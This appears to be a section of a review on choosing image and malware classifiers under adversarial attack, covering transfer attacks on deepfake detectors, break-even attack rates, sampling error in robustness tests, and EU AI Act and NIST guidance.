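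Ordinary test scores can stay high in this field while resistance to attack disappears. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that F1, a score that combines missed malware and false alarms, stayed "deceptively stable" as detection of adversarial malware collapsed. Data poisoning, in which wrongly labelled adversarial programs enter the training set, caused the collapse, so the result is not evidence about augmentation. Training on correctly labelled adversarial programs made evasion harder.

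Studies of malware often report attack success rates, which are not comparable between detectors that catch different samples before the attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore attacks only samples that every detector catches at the same false-alarm rate. This makes the comparison fair, but the weakest detector largely determines which samples remain, and these tend to be the easiest to recognise.

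Lucas and colleagues re-tested a defence that hides a random quarter of each program's executable bytes. It reduced one attack's success rate from 86% to 65%, but it also reduced ordinary detection from 96% to 56% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If both results applied to the same programs, the share of malware caught under attack would rise only from about 13% to 20%.

### Black-box and transfer attacks

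Attackers outside a company rarely have its model, but they can alter inputs to fool models they do have and hope that the changes transfer to it. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this on detectors of AI-generated images. They altered 24,000 real and generated images to fool seven detectors at once, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and then ran other detectors on the altered images. All of these other detectors performed worse.

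High clean accuracy did not protect detectors when attackers knew the model, either. Eddoubi and colleagues found all seven detectors susceptible to direct attacks, including two that were 99% accurate on unaltered pictures. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) likewise found serious losses under attack in seven recent detectors. Neither result isolates the effect of augmentation, because the detectors also differ in design.

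As in the 2017 Mixup test, a network may do well against adversarial images transferred from other models only because it differs from those models. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore use their dataset only to show that a detector is not robust, since one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

There is little evidence on whether transfer attacks rank augmented models in the same order as white-box attacks do. In the 2017 test, Mixup did better than ordinary training under both kinds of attack, though by very different margins. In the label-smoothing experiment by Fu and colleagues, transferred images gave the same ranking as the strongest white-box attacks, but ordinary 20-step PGD gave the opposite one. These pairs of models are too few to show how a larger set of augmented models would rank.

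Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *PDA*, observed that black-box robustness tended to rise with clean accuracy. They saw this within single networks during training, not in a comparison between finished models. The pattern also appeared only after their method, which adds adversarial noise of varying strength, had introduced more varied examples. Earlier in the same runs, black-box robustness fell while clean accuracy rose. The finding therefore offers little support for choosing between models by clean accuracy.

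White-box results in the same paper show that a ranking can depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.1% for a network trained with random noise and 89.6% for one trained with the new method. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, their accuracy fell to 11.6% and 44.9%, respectively, but under a different attack that limits the ℓ2 distance, both scored 55.2%.

### Real attacks and laboratory tests

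Nearly all the figures in this section come from researchers attacking models in a laboratory. The clearest evidence of attacks on a deployed system comes from Stimberg and colleagues at Google, who had seen people use similar obfuscations to get past the company's image filters. They do not report how often this succeeded or what harm followed.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested commercial detectors. One test used a fake picture that had spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market before people recognised it as fake. Adding noise computed on a public detector changed a commercial detector's output from fake, with 70% confidence, to real, with 91% confidence. The harm in 2023 came from the original picture, and only the researchers' later version evaded the detector. Neither example documents harm that resulted from choosing a model by its clean accuracy or from a particular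 augmentation.

Evading a malware classifier in the laboratory is also easier than evading a complete security product. Lucas and colleagues note that real products combine several kinds of analysis, including watching what a program does when it runs, and an attacker has to get past all of them. They tested only one type of Windows program that had not been compressed or encrypted, because their attacks worked only on those.

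## Choosing a model when attacks are expected

Attackers can change anything from the bytes of a program to the colours of a photograph, so a published robust accuracy seldom applies to a particular system. A developer who expects attacks has to test the candidate models directly. The developer should set most of the test's rules before seeing any results, because it is easy to prefer the attack budget at which a favourite model does well.

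### A selection procedure

1. Write down the threat model, including how large a change would still serve the attacker's purpose.
2. Set a minimum clean accuracy and drop every candidate below it.
3. Attack the remaining candidates on validation images at several budgets, using a strong ensemble such as AutoAttack and at least one adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for the particular model.
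4. Drop any candidate that another one beats on both clean and robust accuracy.
5. Choose among the rest by the expected attack rate and the cost of errors.
6. Measure the chosen model once, on test images that played no part in the earlier steps, and report the result whatever it is.

Pixel budgets may not fit the threat model at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases, and attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A test for that detector should therefore include cropped, masked and blurred pages. Pixel budgets suit an attacker who has a copy of the model or can query it freely. According to the report,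 recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The minimum clean accuracy depends on what users will tolerate when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium, in that a company might accept a loss of 2 points but find a model that loses 10 unusable. For a malware detector, a limit on false alarms would be more useful than a minimum accuracy.

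*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on classifiers that can decline to answer, measures accuracy at several ℓ∞ budgets (0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8/255) and checks its main results with 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Testing at only one budget can mislead because the ranking of models can change with the budget. In *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), one published model was more robust than another at 2/255 but less robust at 8/255, while a third was the most robust at every perturbation size. A developer who finds a model like the third can choose it. Otherwise, the developer has to use the threat model to decide which budget matters.

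The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues cites work in which adaptive attacks broke 13 published defences. For a network trained with Mixup or label smoothing, an adaptive attack might use many restarts, a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and adversarial images made against a network trained with hard labels. The developer should also attack the exact version that will be deployed. Companies often compress models for phones by storing their weights with fewer digits, and the report warns that the resulting errors can reduce robustness.

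Each result should include the augmentation type, the probability of applying it, the training loss and the rule for choosing the checkpoint, because soft labels can inflate a PGD score and late checkpoints can be less robust.

### The break-even attack rate

Suppose attackers alter a share q of all inputs. A model's expected accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

If model A leads by Δc points on clean inputs and model B leads by Δr points under attack, B has the higher expected accuracy once q exceeds

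q* = Δc / (Δc + Δr).

The table applies this to four ResNet-50 networks from the survey by Gavrikov and Keuper:

| Training | Clean | Under PGD, 0.5/255 | Expected, q = 2% | Expected, q = 10% | Expected, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.36% | 22.28% | 76.3% | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| NoisyMix | 77.05% | 50.70% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 69.1% |
| torchvision V2 | 80.34% | 39.90% | 79.5% | 76.3% | 68.2% |
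| Adversarial training at 0.5/255 | 73.74% | 65.11% | 73.6% | 72.9% | 71.2% |

NoisyMix has higher overall accuracy than PixMix once more than about 1.1% of inputs are attacked (0.31/(0.31 + 28.42)). The adversarially trained network outperforms torchvision V2 only when that share exceeds about 21% (6.60/(6.60 + 25.21)).

Torchvision V2 beats PixMix on both measures, so a developer who could download all four would have no reason to consider PixMix. Torchvision V2 has the highest clean accuracy of the 48 models in the survey, and the highest expected accuracy at any attack rate below 21%. The network trained against attacks of 0.5/255 is the best choice between 21% and 57%, and the one trained against 1/255 is the best above 57%. NoisyMix has a large lead over PixMix but is not the best of the 48 at any attack rate. If the developer requires at least 77% clean accuracy, which excludes every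 adversarially trained network, NoisyMix becomes the best choice at attack rates above 23%.

The break-even rate is often lower at the standard budgets, where ordinary networks misclassify nearly every attacked image. With the average clean and robust accuracies Bunzel collected, an adversarially trained model overtakes an ordinary one of similar design at attack rates of about 4% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, 12% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100.

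All these figures treat every error as equally costly. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) brings in the cost of errors and the extra cost of making a model robust. If an error on an attacked input costs w times as much as an ordinary error, model B is the cheaper choice once

w × q/(1 − q) > Δc/Δr.

If an error under attack does ten times the harm of an error on a clean image (w = 10), the break-even attack rate between torchvision V2 and the adversarially trained network falls from 21% to 2.6%. For a content filter, letting through one illegal picture may well do more than ten times the harm of blocking a holiday photograph.

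In the same paper's example, an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and attackers alter 1% of inputs. A robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, before counting its extra cost. This assumes that the ordinary model fails on every attacked input and that attacks do not lower the robust model's accuracy. If the robust model had only 50% accuracy under attack, it would need about 94.5% on clean inputs. A robust model with 94.55% accuracy on all inputs would make 5,000 fewer errors per million inputs than the ordinary model, so an extra cost of $10,000 per million inputs would pay off only if an average error cost more than $2.

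### Attackers who choose and adapt

Developers rarely know q. The phishing case gives a rate of about 2%, but only among pages the detector had classified with low confidence. At 2%, NoisyMix would be better than PixMix, and torchvision V2 would be better than the adversarially trained network. However, the phishing attackers did not use PGD, so the robust accuracies in the table would not predict how well these networks would do against them.

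The attack rate can also depend on the model. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) treats the choice as a game in which the attacker decides whether to attack. If one model is better on both measures, the developer should always use it. Otherwise, there may be no stable answer. For example, an attack may be worth the effort against the accurate model but not against the robust one. Attacks then stop after the developer deploys the robust model, which makes it seem safe to return to the accurate one. The attack rate recorded for one model is therefore a poor estimate of the rate another would face.

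Expected accuracy also assumes that attacked inputs resemble the test set, but a determined attacker chooses which inputs to submit. Suppose an attacker has five banned pictures and needs to get only one past the network. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 1 − 0.651⁵, or 88%, against the adversarially trained network and 99% against torchvision V2. The robust network's advantage falls from 25 points with a single picture to 11 points with five. Blocking an account after its first failed attempt would preserve more of the advantage.

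Attackers also benefit from choosing which input to change. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* points out that an attacker with unlimited inputs can probably find one that needs only a tiny change to fool the model. It advises against ranking models by the smallest successful perturbation in a test, because that value approaches zero for every model as the test set grows.

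The break-even rates in the ResNet-50 example also depend on a single PGD attack at 0.5/255. Torchvision V2 was trained on the soft labels of Mixup and CutMix, so a stronger attack might lower its score more than the adversarially trained network's. If its true robust accuracy were 30% and the other network's score stayed the same, the break-even rate would fall from 21% to 16%. At 4/255, torchvision V2 would probably fail on nearly every image, and a network trained only against 0.5/255 might do little better. The developer could then choose between them by clean accuracy, but would do better to look for other candidates.

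### Sampling error

Robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Using 10,000 images would narrow the interval to ±1 point but would take ten times as much computation.

Comparing two models on separate sets of 1,000 images is less precise still, with an interval of about ±4.4 points for the difference. Testing both on the same images usually helps, because some images are easy to attack and others hard for almost any model. Only the images on which the models disagree affect the comparison. If model B alone is correct on b images and model A alone on a images, the difference is (b − a)/n, with a standard error of

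√(a + b − (b − a)²/n) / n.

For example, suppose model A has 50% robust accuracy and model B has 53% on the same 1,000 images. They disagree on 90 images, with only B correct on 60 and only A correct on 30. B's lead of 3 points has a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the models were tested on separate sets of images, the same lead could easily be chance. Using the same images gives no advantage if the models disagree on about half of them, as they would if their errors were unrelated.

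This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images, which is enough for a developer who will deploy one set of weights. Someone choosing an augmentation method for future training also needs several training runs of each method, because changing the random seed can affect robust accuracy as much as switching to a better augmentation method.

Testing many candidates makes the winner look better than it is. If ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 50% and the developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 images, the highest score will average about 52.4%. If the models are tested on the same images and disagree as rarely as A and B do, the highest score will average about 1 point too high. Every saved checkpoint counts as another candidate. The final measurement on untouched test images corrects for this, but only if the developer does not choose another model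 after a disappointing result.

### Cheaper tests

Strong attacks take a lot of computation. For an image that resists every attack, the standard version of AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries, while a short PGD run takes 20 gradient steps. Robust models take the most computation to evaluate, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it finds an adversarial example.

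A developer can avoid much of this work by using a weak attack only to eliminate models, because any attack gives an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose five candidates with similar clean accuracy score 60%, 52%, 47%, 44% and 30% under short PGD. AutoAttack lowers the first to 20% and the second to 49%. The other three cannot reach 49%, so they need no further testing. Choosing by PGD score alone would have selected the first model.

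Starting with the smallest budget saves more time, because the attacks at larger budgets can skip images the model has already misclassified at a smaller one. This also guarantees that measured robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows.

Measures that involve no attack are less useful. None of the predictors that Gavrikov and Keuper tested was sufficient on its own. One was the critical band, the range of coarse to fine detail in which added noise disrupts recognition. They report that networks with a wider band were more robust to attack if they had been adversarially trained, but less robust otherwise. The most robust networks did stand out in having almost no ability to recognise images from fine detail alone. But they were all adversarially trained, and a developer could learn that more easily from the training record.

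They also recommend ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten kinds of image corruption, as a test of general robustness that takes little compute. Accuracy on it predicted most of their other results better than clean accuracy did, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, but it did not correlate with accuracy under PGD. Decision-function roughness matched the PGD rankings more closely in the CIFAR experiments, but it poorly estimates how often an attack succeeds.

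### Composite scores

Some researchers combine clean and robust accuracy into one number, which makes models easy to rank but hides an assumption about how common attacks are. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports many results as averages over clean and attacked inputs. In one test against ℓ2 attacks, its method raised the average from 81.37% to 82.96%. A reader cannot tell from the average alone whether clean accuracy, robust accuracy or both improved.

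A simple average of clean and robust accuracy equals expected accuracy when attackers alter half of all inputs (q = 50%). By that measure, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 beats torchvision V2 by 9 points, but torchvision V2 is the better choice if attackers alter fewer than 21% of inputs and all errors are equally harmful.

Hesse and colleagues let users adjust the weights in their overall score, which at least makes the assumption visible. They also warn that each test is only a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure, and that other tests might lead to different conclusions. Bunzel reports robust accuracy and the loss of clean accuracy separately. This is more useful to a developer with a particular attack rate in mind, who can calculate the expected accuracy from the two numbers.

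### The EU AI Act and NIST guidance

The EU's AI Act treats accuracy and resistance to attack as separate properties. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike most research on adversarial examples, the Act places them under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to mean coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies.

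The EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used (Article 15), and to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested (Article 13). Article 15 also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use adversarial examples. High clean accuracy alone would therefore not meet the requirements, but Article 15 doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score for testing robustness. It leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

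Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, set new dates, partly because technical standards were late. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

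In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues write that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack, and that it may be impossible to maximise both. They advise researchers to measure accuracy and robustness together and plot one against the other. On such a plot, torchvision V2, NoisyMix and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would all be defensible choices, because none beats another on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues leave the choice between such models to each organisation. Their guidance is voluntary, and they deliberately recommend no acceptable level of risk.

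### When clean accuracy is enough

If nobody has a reason to alter the inputs, q is zero and clean accuracy is the right measure. This may be true of a camera that sorts parts inside a factory. A developer might still test the model on blurred or badly lit images, though clean accuracy has been a fairly good guide to performance on those.

Clean accuracy can also guide the choice when it rises and falls with robustness. It did so among the pretrained models that Stimberg and colleagues tested on visibly altered photographs. The same was roughly true of adversarially trained networks that differed in augmentation and had stopped training at their most robust checkpoint. A developer can check whether the pattern holds for a new pool of models by attacking a sample of them.

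Protection outside the model may reduce the need for the model itself to be robust. A company can limit queries, which makes black-box attacks harder, or have people review doubtful cases, as with the phishing detector. However, human review will miss attacks that make the model confident in a wrong answer, because only doubtful cases reach the reviewers. Automatic detection of adversarial examples is less promising. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that it is as hard as classifying them correctly.
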